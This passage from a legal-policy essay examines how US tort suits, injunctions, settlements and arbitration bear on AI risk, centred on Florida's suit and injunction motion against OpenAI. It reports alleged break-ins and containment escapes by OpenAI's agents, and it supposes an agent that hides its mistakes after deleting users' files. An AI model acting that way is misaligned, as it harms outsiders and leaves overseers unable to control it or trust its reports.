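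No one could sue after human extinction, so Weil wants courts to charge for the risk beforehand, through punitive damages. But American wrongful death law mostly compensates relatives for what they lose, and almost no state compensates for the dead person's own loss of life. If everyone died at once and without pain, no relatives would be left with a loss, so a jury that calculated punitive damages strictly from existing compensation rules would value extinction at zero. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he wants states to change the rule because it also undervalues deaths in smaller disasters.

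### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, whose article in the online legal magazine Lawfare had given tort law a smaller role. They would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They think tort law could help fill the gap until there is meaningful regulation, and could then give developers a reason to follow the rules and go beyond them. Weil calls this treating tort law as a "gap-filler".

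Van der Merwe and colleagues think regulation is needed partly because damages can't deter harms larger than a company's capitalisation. They also worry that the company most confident in its model's safety will be the keenest to release it, even if that confidence is irrational, and that the threat of damages won't stop it. A regulator can require the same precautions from every company.

Weil answers that regulators don't know which precautions to require. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear power station safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so no rules short of a ban could guarantee safety. Strict liability leaves the problem to the developers, who know most about their own systems, and rewards them for finding new precautions. Because developers may be overconfident, he would require them to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models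 with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover its model, or investors to put up the capital instead, could not release it.

The two sides are therefore closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Mandatory insurance of this kind is a licensing system in which an insurer makes much of the decision, and Weil concedes that it is a hybrid of liability and regulation. He also accepts that other tools are needed where warning incidents are unlikely, where a foreign government might steal a model, or where one developer's release pushes a rival to be careless.

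The remaining disagreement is largely about which laws a legislature should pass. Van der Merwe and colleagues can call tort law a stopgap because much of it already exists, but Weil's version mostly doesn't. He was still presenting it in February 2026, at a talk listed by Harvard College (2026), and no American court appears to have made a developer pay damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen. He expects the punitive damages to need legislation, and the insurance requirement certainly would. That weakens the case for liability as an alternative to regulation, because a legislature willing to pass these laws could probably also regulate developers directly.

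Weil doesn't find the history of such legislation encouraging. He told Filan that when American legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes that lawmakers will one day be alarmed enough to consider banning the most capable models, and that making developers pay for the risks they take will then look like the moderate option.

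## Can a court stop a dangerous model before it does harm?

If a plaintiff can show that harm is coming, a judge can issue an injunction forbidding the conduct that would cause it, whereas damages come only after someone is hurt. Injunctions also need no new law, unlike Weil's punitive damages. On 28 September 2026, Florida asked a state judge for an injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without an independent third party's approval.

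### How a preliminary injunction works

To seek a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff must first file a lawsuit and then a motion, with evidence such as documents and sworn statements. The defendant responds, and a judge decides without a jury, normally after a hearing. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order sooner, sometimes before the defendant has replied, but in federal court the order initially lasts at most 14 days.

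Courts can rule on emergency requests quickly. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (Vermont Superior Court, 2026), a man asked on 4 March for an order to stop OpenAI from altering its model, in which he claimed to have identified four "entities". The court denied the request the next day.

Federal judges apply a four-part test from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case in which environmental groups tried to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar off California because it could injure whales. The plaintiff must show that:

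- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime without an order;
- the balance of hardships is in its favour;
- an order would serve the public interest.

Irreparable harm is harm that money can't compensate for, such as a death. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the Supreme Court said was too lenient. It ruled for the Navy mainly because the need for realistic training outweighed the harm to whales. A developer backed by the federal government could make a similar argument about competition with China.

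Florida's test is similar. The plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood of success, a likelihood of irreparable harm, that damages would not be an adequate remedy, and that the order would serve the public interest. Many plaintiffs fail on the first requirement alone. In March 2025, a federal judge denied Elon Musk a preliminary injunction against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company because he hadn't shown that he was likely to win.

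A plaintiff who gets the order usually has to post security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. On the assumptions used earlier, a four-week delay to a release would cost Anthropic about $260 million, and few private plaintiffs could guarantee that much. Florida's rules let a judge waive this requirement for the state, which gives an attorney general a large advantage over private plaintiffs.

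Either side can appeal at once, and an order normally stays in force during the appeal unless a court suspends it. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it for every day it continues or jail the people responsible. For this to be fair, the order must say precisely what it forbids. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026) describes an easy case, in which a federal judge barred OpenAI from calling any feature of its Sora video generator "cameo" or anything confusingly similar.

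### How likely does a catastrophe have to be?

A catastrophe caused by AI would be irreparable. Courts sometimes treat even a financial loss as irreparable if the defendant couldn't pay for it, so the judgment-proof problem, which weakens damages, can help a plaintiff who wants an injunction. The plaintiff would have more difficulty showing that the harm is likely.

In 1986 the federal judge Richard Posner proposed a rule that weighs probabilities against stakes instead. A judge should grant the injunction if:

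P × H(plaintiff) > (1 − P) × H(defendant)

P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. H(plaintiff) is the irreparable harm the plaintiff would suffer before trial if the court issued no order, and H(defendant) is the harm an order would do to the defendant.

Suppose a four-week pause for testing would remove a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion and the pause costs the developer $260 million. Posner's rule favours the pause if the plaintiff has at least a 12% chance of winning. Under *Winter* the same plaintiff could fail two of the test's requirements, because neither a 12% chance of winning nor a 0.2% chance of catastrophe is "likely" in any ordinary sense.

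Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, thought courts could still accept a lower likelihood of harm where the plaintiff's case was very strong. The federal appeals court for the western states still accepts "serious questions" about the merits if the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff, but it also requires that irreparable harm be likely. A plaintiff worried about a one in 500 chance of a major harm would do better to rely on a smaller, nearly certain harm from the same conduct.

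### Why states plead public nuisance

Most tort claims need an injured plaintiff, but a state can sue for public nuisance without one if the defendant unreasonably interferes with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. Traditional cases involved nuisances such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. A court can order the defendant to abate the nuisance (end it or pay to clean it up), and the state doesn't have to trace each injury to a particular victim. This makes the claim attractive for harms that are widespread or haven't happened yet.

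States have had mixed results suing manufacturers for public nuisance. Rhode Island persuaded a jury in 2006 that lead paint was a public nuisance, but the state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 2008, partly because the companies no longer controlled the paint once it was on walls. California's courts took the opposite view of similar facts, because the manufacturers had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. The manufacturers in the California case settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years of litigation.

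Public nuisance claims over opioids have fared much better in settlement talks than on appeal. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million, but the state's supreme court threw the order out in 2021. Ohio's supreme court ruled in 2024 that the state's product liability statute barred such claims. Yet drug companies, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle opioid suits, many of which relied on public nuisance.

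The closest parallel to what Florida wants is an early climate suit in which several states asked a court to cap power companies' emissions. The US Supreme Court rejected the request in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), holding that Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. Later climate suits have relied on state law and mostly asked for money, and courts have disagreed about whether these suits can go ahead.

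One of Florida's own precedents is unhelpful to its motion against OpenAI. In 2001 a state appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun makers. The court said that a defendant must control the activity that creates the nuisance, and it described the county's request for redesigned guns as an attempt to regulate firearms "through the medium of the judiciary". OpenAI could similarly describe Florida's motion as an attempt to regulate AI through the courts.

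The control requirement is less of a problem for Florida than it was for Miami-Dade, though. A gun maker can't do much about a gun it has sold, but ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI controls or rents, and OpenAI can change it for every user at once. OpenAI has even more control over a model that is still in training.

### *Florida v. OpenAI*

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, is mostly about ChatGPT's existing users. Four of its ten claims allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices under Florida's consumer protection statute. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Every claim except fraudulent misrepresentation also names Sam Altman personally.

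Florida alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped people plan mass shootings and collected children's data without their parents' consent. Like the Raines, it alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing short. Florida says OpenAI did this to launch the model a day before a Google release. Only a small part of the case concerns catastrophic risk. In its defective design claim, Florida argues that OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT even though, by their own account, it could cause human extinction.

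The case then spent part of the summer in federal court. A defendant can move a state lawsuit there without permission if the suit raises a federal question, and the plaintiff then has to ask a federal judge to send it back. Florida had tried to prevent this by disclaiming any federal claim, but one of its four consumer claims treats breaches of a federal children's privacy law as unfair practices under Florida law, and OpenAI moved the case. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July Florida called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and an attempt at delay. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported on 14 September that a federal judge had returned the case to state court.

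Two weeks later Florida asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists the six orders the state wants, most of which resemble something in the complaint.

| OpenAI would have to stop | Did the June complaint ask for this? | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval | No | It affects work done outside Florida, and there is no agreed standard for approval |
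| Offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Not by name | OpenAI would have to check users' ages |
| Collecting data from Florida children under 13 without written notice | Yes, together with parental consent | A federal privacy law already covers this |
| Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy, or failing to warn about them | Yes, in similar words | The judge has to decide which statements are misleading |
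| Misrepresenting that ChatGPT has human attributes | Not by name | It could restrict what ChatGPT writes, such as the word "I" |
| Letting ChatGPT solicit engagement by prolonging conversations | Not by name | A useful follow-up question also prolongs a conversation |

Only the first order could do much to prevent a catastrophe, but the complaint supports it least. A preliminary injunction is meant to preserve the plaintiff's chance of getting what it sued for, so judges are reluctant to use one to grant a different kind of relief. Florida can answer that it asked the court to abate a nuisance and "halt the threat of future harm". It could also amend the complaint.

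The consumer statute also may not cover training a model that nobody can yet buy. It applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing something, and training such a model isn't obviously any of these. Florida would probably have to justify the first order under public nuisance law instead, and explain how an unreleased model already interferes with the public's rights.

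*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida cites as evidence of danger a series of break-ins by OpenAI's agents, including one at the AI company Hugging Face, and an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Florida also cites Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused them of "gambling with our lives". FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* also reports a warning from an OpenAI board member about losing control of AI systems.

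This is much better evidence than most plaintiffs have when they predict harm. The break-ins happened, and a court can generally use OpenAI's and Altman's own statements against them. The evidence shows that OpenAI's agents have harmed outsiders and could do so again. It doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely before a trial, but Florida may not need to prove that. Another break-in would be enough if the judge thinks money couldn't repair the harm.

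Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that Florida also argues it has to show only that its legal claims are likely to succeed, and doesn't have to show irreparable harm. Courts often relax the test in this way when the government enforces a statute that provides for injunctions, because the legislature has already decided that violations are harmful. If the judge agrees, the probability of a catastrophe would matter much less.

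Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes Florida's lawyers as saying that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" such an injunction. This exaggerates Altman's position. He had called for the industry to slow down, which is different from a court order that binds OpenAI while its competitors carry on. Uthmeier, the attorney general, invited Altman to join the request. If OpenAI agreed to terms, the judge could turn them into an enforceable order without deciding how dangerous the models are.

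OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, didn't accept the invitation. He said OpenAI wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", and pointed out that it had paused training of its most capable models on the Friday before Florida filed the motion. The pause helps OpenAI because it makes harm in the next few weeks less likely. But courts don't usually let a defendant avoid an injunction by stopping voluntarily if it remains free to start again, and OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Under an injunction, OpenAI could no longer decide for itself when to resume.

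Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By then, more than six weeks had passed since the state filed the motion and over five months since it sued. In the delay model above, a correction has to arrive within 5.8 months if the hazard doubles every four months. The removal to federal court accounts for some of the delay, but Florida also waited until after the summer's break-ins to ask for an order on new models.

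Florida is using the same tactic against Meta. In October Uthmeier asked another court for a temporary injunction to protect children on Meta's platforms, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Meta had tried to end the underlying suit early. *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit* (Bolado, 2026) reports that an appeals court refused on 5 November because Meta hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, so this requirement can evidently hinder defendants too.

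### Eight more states and a suit against five developers

On 14 October Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Most of their allegations concern children and vulnerable users, but Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) notes that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values.

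The order as worded would put the burden of proof on OpenAI, so granting it might impose an indefinite ban. OpenAI would struggle to prove that its next model is aligned, because there is no accepted test for alignment. Florida or Iowa would struggle just as much to prove that the model is dangerous, so it makes a large difference which side bears the burden.

Four advocacy groups went further on 12 November, when Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an immediate order against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Suing five companies at once partly answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out, though developers in China would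 still be free to continue.

A court order that relied on the term "more capable" would be hard to enforce. Epoch AI's index doesn't always show which of two models is more capable, and a model could improve at mathematics without getting better at hacking. A company might also make its existing model more capable by giving it better tools, without training a new one.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, as the Raines partly did, which requires them to have lost money or property. None of them has suffered a cyberattack or a pandemic. Hayes reports in *Nonprofits Allege OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic Can't Control Their AI* that the groups say they have had to move staff and money from other projects to deal with "near-daily crises" caused by the companies' models.

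That claim explains why they chose a state court. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an advocacy group can't get standing, the right to bring a case, just by spending money to oppose something. California's supreme court had set a looser standard a year earlier, holding that diverted staff time can count as a loss under the Unfair Competition Law if the group was pursuing its existing mission and not just preparing to sue.

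They also rely heavily on the executives' own warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance AI development would lead to disastrous outcomes. A company can't easily dismiss a risk as fanciful when its own chief executive has put it at one in four. But a judge has to consider what the next model would do before a trial in, say, 2029, and Amodei wasn't estimating that.

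In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs asked a federal court to freeze the development of OpenAI's products and commercial access to them until the company set up an independent council to approve their uses (Courthouse News, *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*). They dropped the suit within months. The following year, a judge dismissed a similar complaint, objecting that much of it consisted of policy grievances that didn't belong in court.

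### Bacteria and black holes

In 1983 scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, planned to spray a potato field with bacteria engineered to protect plants from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal research agency, approved the test, which would have been one of the first deliberate releases of a genetically engineered organism. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued to stop it. Judge John Sirica granted a preliminary injunction in May 1984 (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*).

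Sirica based his order on a 1970 law that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, not on a finding that the bacteria were dangerous. The plaintiffs said NIH hadn't studied the effects properly. The appeals court agreed in 1985, noting that NIH had dealt with the possible spread of the bacteria in a single sentence. It upheld the order against the Berkeley test but lifted a broader one that stopped NIH from approving any other releases. The test finally took place in April 1987, and no one has shown that it did any harm.

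In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho used the same law to try to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared that it might create a black hole or a new form of matter that would destroy the Earth. The collider started up on 10 September, 16 days before the judge dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy*. The judge found no major federal action to review, because the United States had contributed only $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and didn't control the project.

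In 2010, an appeals court upheld the dismissal for lack of standing. It held that a speculative fear of future harm isn't an injury, and that an order against the US government wouldn't have stopped a European machine.

The collider case also shows why courts might want to keep the word "likely". At the $80 quadrillion value used earlier for eight billion lives, a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth is an expected loss of $80 billion, many times what the collider cost. Under Posner's rule, a plaintiff who persuaded a judge to accept a figure like that could stop almost anything. The physicists had a good answer, since cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions with the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, but AI developers have no such natural experiment.

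The outcomes of the two cases depended mostly on whether the judge had something to decide other than the prediction itself. Sirica could ask whether an agency had done the required study, which judges are good at. No judge could ask that about the collider. An injunction over a missing study is also harder to get now than it was in 1984, when that argument worked. *Winter* was itself a case about environmental studies, and the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2010 case about genetically engineered alfalfa that a missing study doesn't automatically justify an injunction.

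OpenAI trains its models with private money and doesn't need a federal agency's permission, so there is usually no federal decision to challenge. A statute that required developers to complete a safety assessment before training or release would give judges a question like the one Sirica faced. Without such a statute, Florida has to ask a county judge to decide whether frontier AI development is unreasonably dangerous, on evidence that experts dispute.

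In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that a judge who can't follow the physics can still examine the people who assessed the risk, including whether they had a stake in the answer and whether their earlier assurances had held up. This approach would count against OpenAI, which stands to earn a great deal from its next model and whose containment measures failed several times in 2026. But it can only give a judge a reason to distrust OpenAI's estimate of the risk, not a better estimate.

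### Speech, state borders and supervision

A judge who is convinced of the danger still has to write an order that survives an appeal. Free speech is a bigger obstacle to such an order than to damages, because American courts are especially hostile to orders that prevent speech in advance. Florida's request about misleading safety claims would probably survive a free speech challenge, since the Constitution doesn't protect false advertising. An order against first-person language or follow-up questions is more vulnerable because it controls what ChatGPT writes. Training a model looks more like conduct than speech, but OpenAI could argue that it is a necessary step in producing speech.

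Courts can set this hostility aside when the danger is large enough. In 1979 the US government asked a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war. He could rely on a statute on nuclear secrets, which Florida can't. The order lasted about six months, until other people published much the same information and the government dropped the case. Similarly, once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, no injunction could recover them.

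Florida's limited authority outside its borders is another obstacle. The court can give OpenAI orders because the company does business in Florida, and those orders can cover what it does elsewhere. But the Supreme Court said in *BMW v. Gore* that one state may not impose its own policy on the whole country by punishing conduct that is lawful in other states. OpenAI can keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT without changing its service elsewhere, but limits on how it trains a model would affect users in every state. With nine states in nine different courts, OpenAI could also face conflicting conditions on a single training run. In an executive order signed in December 2025, President Trump objected to "50 discordant" state standards. The order can't override a state court by itself, but it suggests that the federal government would oppose such conditions.

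A judge worried about this could limit the order to barring OpenAI from offering new models in Florida without independent approval. That order would be far easier to defend, and losing access to the country's third most populous state would matter to OpenAI. But it wouldn't address the danger that Florida has the best evidence for, which is agents escaping during internal training or testing.

Someone would also have to check that OpenAI was complying. Judges sometimes appoint an outside monitor in complicated cases, and Florida's proposed third party would do much the same job. The court would have to decide who was independent enough, what they could inspect and what result would count as approval. If the order left any of this vague, OpenAI could defend itself against contempt by saying it had reasonably misunderstood it. Anyone with the Sora app could see whether OpenAI was still using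 the word "cameo", but a forbidden training run could continue in a data centre for months before an outsider noticed.

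## What do settlements, arbitration and sealed records hide?

People outside OpenAI rarely find out why it released a particular model or what its tests had shown. Discovery can produce documents with this information, but most suits end before anyone outside the case sees them.

### What a lawsuit can teach outsiders

A public trial tests the plaintiff's claims and usually brings the most important internal documents into the open. Other companies learn from the judge's rulings what the law requires of them, and the jury's award sets a dollar value on the harm. Kaley's trial did all of this for social media addiction. Some information came out before her jury sat. According to a court filing that became public in November 2025, Meta found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious, and then dropped the research. Meta says the study's method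 was flawed.

| | Facts | Internal documents | Legal standard | Price of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trial and verdict | A jury tests them | Those the jury sees usually become public | New rulings, which bind other courts only after an appeal | Public |
| Confidential settlement | Outsiders have only the allegations | Only those already in the public file | Earlier rulings survive, but no new ones follow | Hidden |
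| Class action settlement | Outsiders have mostly allegations | Only those already in the public file | Earlier rulings survive, but no new ones follow | Public |
| Arbitration | Mostly hidden | Mostly hidden | None, because other arbitrators can ignore the decision | Usually hidden |
| Protective order or seal | Outsiders can't check some of them | Only the court and the parties see them | The judge can still rule publicly | No direct effect |

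The company that pays still learns from the case, even if the details stay secret. Secrecy mainly prevents its competitors, regulators and insurers from learning too, which matters because a competitor's model may have the same fault.

### The Character.AI settlements

Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death ended without a trial. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had hired both founders. The same defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN. These appear to be the suit two Texas families filed in December 2024 and the three suits families filed in September 2025.

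The filings disclosed little else. The Florida filing announced a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* noted that none of the documents gave the terms, and that judges still had to approve them. The parties to Garcia's case had 90 days to finalise the deal. In July 2026, well after that deadline, the terms were still not public, according to Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review of the company's contract with its users.

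Garcia's case was due for trial in November 2026 and might have produced the first verdict on whether a chatbot caused a death. The settlement leaves only the May 2025 ruling on the pleadings, which other judges can follow or ignore. Future plaintiffs and insurers trying to price the risk don't know how much Garcia received. Outsiders also can't tell whether the settlement required any change to the product.

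The litigation over Character.AI continues, and accounts differ on how much of it the company has settled. Dupré wrote in March 2026 that Character.AI had settled only one suit, but Duffy's count of five, which is based on court documents, seems more reliable. Google was still fighting some related cases that month. Kentucky's attorney general also sued Character.AI the day after the January filing, and a private settlement can't stop a state from pursuing its own claims.

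When a family settles a lawsuit against a company, the family gets guaranteed money and both sides avoid years in court. The company also avoids a precedent, which matters more to it because it expects to be sued again. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that defendants who appear in court repeatedly will settle cases that might produce rules against them and fight those that might produce rules in their favor. If AI developers do this, public rulings will make the law look more favorable to them than it would if every case went to judgment.

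### A settlement that the public could read

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was far more open. Three authors sued on behalf of a class that came to include the owners of books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. A class settlement binds people who took no part in negotiating it, so a federal judge must review the terms and class members must have a chance to object.

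The two sides filed their agreement publicly on 5 September 2025. At a hearing three days later, Judge Alsup refused to approve it until the lawyers gave him a final list of the books and a clearer claims process. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September. Under the agreement, Anthropic would pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books and destroy its pirated files, and authors could still sue over what its models write. Authors negotiating with other developers could now cite the payment per book, which was four times the lowest award that federal law normally allows for an infringed work and 2% of the highest.

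Even so, the settlement ended the case before a jury could decide whether Anthropic had infringed wilfully. It also prevented an appeals court from reviewing Alsup's ruling that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use.

Suits over deaths and injuries seldom produce settlements like this one. Anthropic copied every book in much the same way, but each chatbot user has a different medical history and different conversations, so judges rarely let injured people sue as a class. Public settlement terms are more likely to come from a suit by a state, such as the one that ended with Meta's settlement over teenagers.

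### Who has agreed to arbitrate?

In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. The public can't attend, and courts can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds. A company normally requires arbitration through a clause in its terms of use. Since 2011 the US Supreme Court has let companies use these clauses to bar class actions too.

Frontier developers differ on whether consumers must arbitrate disputes. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require arbitration of "any claims arising out of or relating to these Terms or our Services". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) don't mention arbitration and send disputes "exclusively" to courts in San Francisco. Google (2026) names the courts of Santa Clara County in its general terms, but requires individual arbitration for some consumer disputes in a separate agreement for its online store.

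Character.AI's arbitration clause resembles OpenAI's but also makes the proceedings confidential and requires users to file any claim within a year or lose it. These details come from Terms.Law and may be inaccurate, since the site wrongly lists Anthropic as requiring arbitration. Character.AI has relied on the clause in court, though, so the clause does exist. The terms were still dated 27 August 2025 when ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, last captured them in October 2026.

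| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a dispute goes | Arbitration | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in Santa Clara County | Confidential arbitration |
| Class actions | Barred | No bar | No bar in the general terms | Barred |
| Can a new user opt out of arbitration? | Yes, within 30 days | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, within 30 days |
| Limit on what the company owes | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is more | $100 or what the user paid, whichever is more |
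| Do the terms bind an injured stranger? | No | No | No | No |

Courts often refuse to enforce limits like these when someone has been seriously injured, and Google's terms exempt gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But a limit of $100 may discourage a victim from suing at all. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) lists a mother who testified as Jane Doe among the witnesses at a September 2025 Senate hearing. According to Futurism, she said Character.AI was holding her son to a contract he "supposedly signed when he was 15". He was then living in a psychiatric care facility.

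Some users may never have agreed to a company's terms in a legally binding way. ChatGPT's homepage says that anyone who sends a message accepts the terms, but a user can send one without noticing that sentence. Class Action's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, a law firm's blog post from May 2026, describes a privacy suit whose outcome could depend almost entirely on whether the terms are enforceable. The plaintiff claims to represent millions of users and seeks $5,000 for each violation. If the terms are enforceable, each user would have to go to arbitration separately.

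A child's right to back out of a contract has limits. *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2025) describes a Texas federal case over a drone maker's app that shows how hard it is to hold a minor to terms accepted with a click. *Arbitration in the Fifth* (Volker, 2026) reports a later Texas federal court ruling that parents could bind their children to arbitrate with a fencing association. A developer that gets a parent to approve a teenager's account may therefore have a stronger arbitration clause than one that lets the teenager sign up alone.

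The Texas suit against Character.AI shows how long these arguments can take. Google and the two founders argued in March 2025 that the parents had to arbitrate under Character.AI's terms even though they hadn't signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). Judge Roy Payne granted the request on 23 April. In his order, he gave no reasons beyond those he had stated aloud, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025).

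One of the two families then won a partial decision from the arbitrator, who found that the child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause. The family asked the court to restart its case (Mealey's, *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay*, 1 October 2025), and the judge agreed (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 21 October 2025). The family had spent six months establishing where it could sue, and the defendants settled less than three months later.

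Google was relying on a contract it wasn't a party to. Microsoft has tried something similar, arguing in a motion in an antitrust case that ChatGPT subscribers were suing it to get around OpenAI's arbitration clause (Riley, 2025, *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit*). So a developer's terms might also protect its investors and suppliers.

Arbitration clauses can't bind people who never accepted them, such as Suzanne Adams's estate or the victims of a cyberattack. It is less clear whether they bind a dead user's relatives. A clause that would have bound the user can also bind the estate in a survival action, but California courts have often let relatives pursue a wrongful death claim in court.

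The 12 coordinated suits against OpenAI are all in court. Bad publicity may discourage OpenAI from invoking the arbitration clause against bereaved families. In 2024, Disney tried to use the terms of a streaming trial to force a widower into arbitration after his wife died of an allergic reaction at a Disney World restaurant. Disney dropped the attempt within days of the story reaching the press.

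Arbitration is therefore most likely to hide small losses to paying users, some of which could be warning incidents. Suppose an agent deletes the files of 1,000 subscribers because it has learned to hide its mistakes. OpenAI's terms put similar claims into batches of up to 50, each with its own arbitrator, if 25 or more claimants with the same lawyers file within 90 days. If all 1,000 subscribers filed this way, their claims would be split among at least 20 arbitrators. Each would see only part of the pattern, and the public might not see any of it.

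### Protective orders and seals

Evidence can remain secret even when a case stays in court. Under a protective order, each side can use the other's documents for the lawsuit but can't share them. A seal keeps a document in the court's file out of public view. Judges often grant protective orders because both sides want them. The plaintiff gets the documents sooner, and the defendant doesn't have to argue over each page.

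When OpenAI answered the Raines' suit, it filed Adam's full conversations under seal, citing their sensitivity. Sealing them was probably right, since they record a boy's most private thoughts. But OpenAI's main defence relies on those conversations, so nobody outside the case can check it.

Companies can also use confidentiality against the victim's own family. At the Senate hearing, Garcia said that Character.AI had called her son's last messages "confidential trade secrets", according to Futurism. A competitor could probably learn nothing from one child's messages that it couldn't learn by using the app.

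### What came out of *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI had almost the opposite result from Garcia's. The trial decided very little, but outsiders learned a good deal from it. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* reports that he wanted more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm and both men removed.

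The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. OpenAI didn't have to show that it had behaved well, because it "only had to prove the clock had run", as the trial lawyer James Rubinowitz told CNA.

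By then the jury had heard two weeks of testimony about how OpenAI's leaders made decisions. More had come out before the trial, including a deposition in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, discussed a 52-page memo he had written accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Florida sued OpenAI two weeks after the verdict. Its complaint uses testimony from Musk's case and a *New Yorker* investigation to portray Altman as repeatedly choosing speed over safety, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. The jury made no finding on these claims, so Florida still has to prove them.

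Other lawsuits may not make as much public as Musk's did. He was rich enough to refuse any settlement, he ran a competing AI company, and the damages he asked for would have gone to somebody else. A bereaved family has much stronger reasons to accept an offer. Even Musk's case mostly revealed information about money and control of the company he sued, because those were the issues in dispute.

### When secrecy hid a danger

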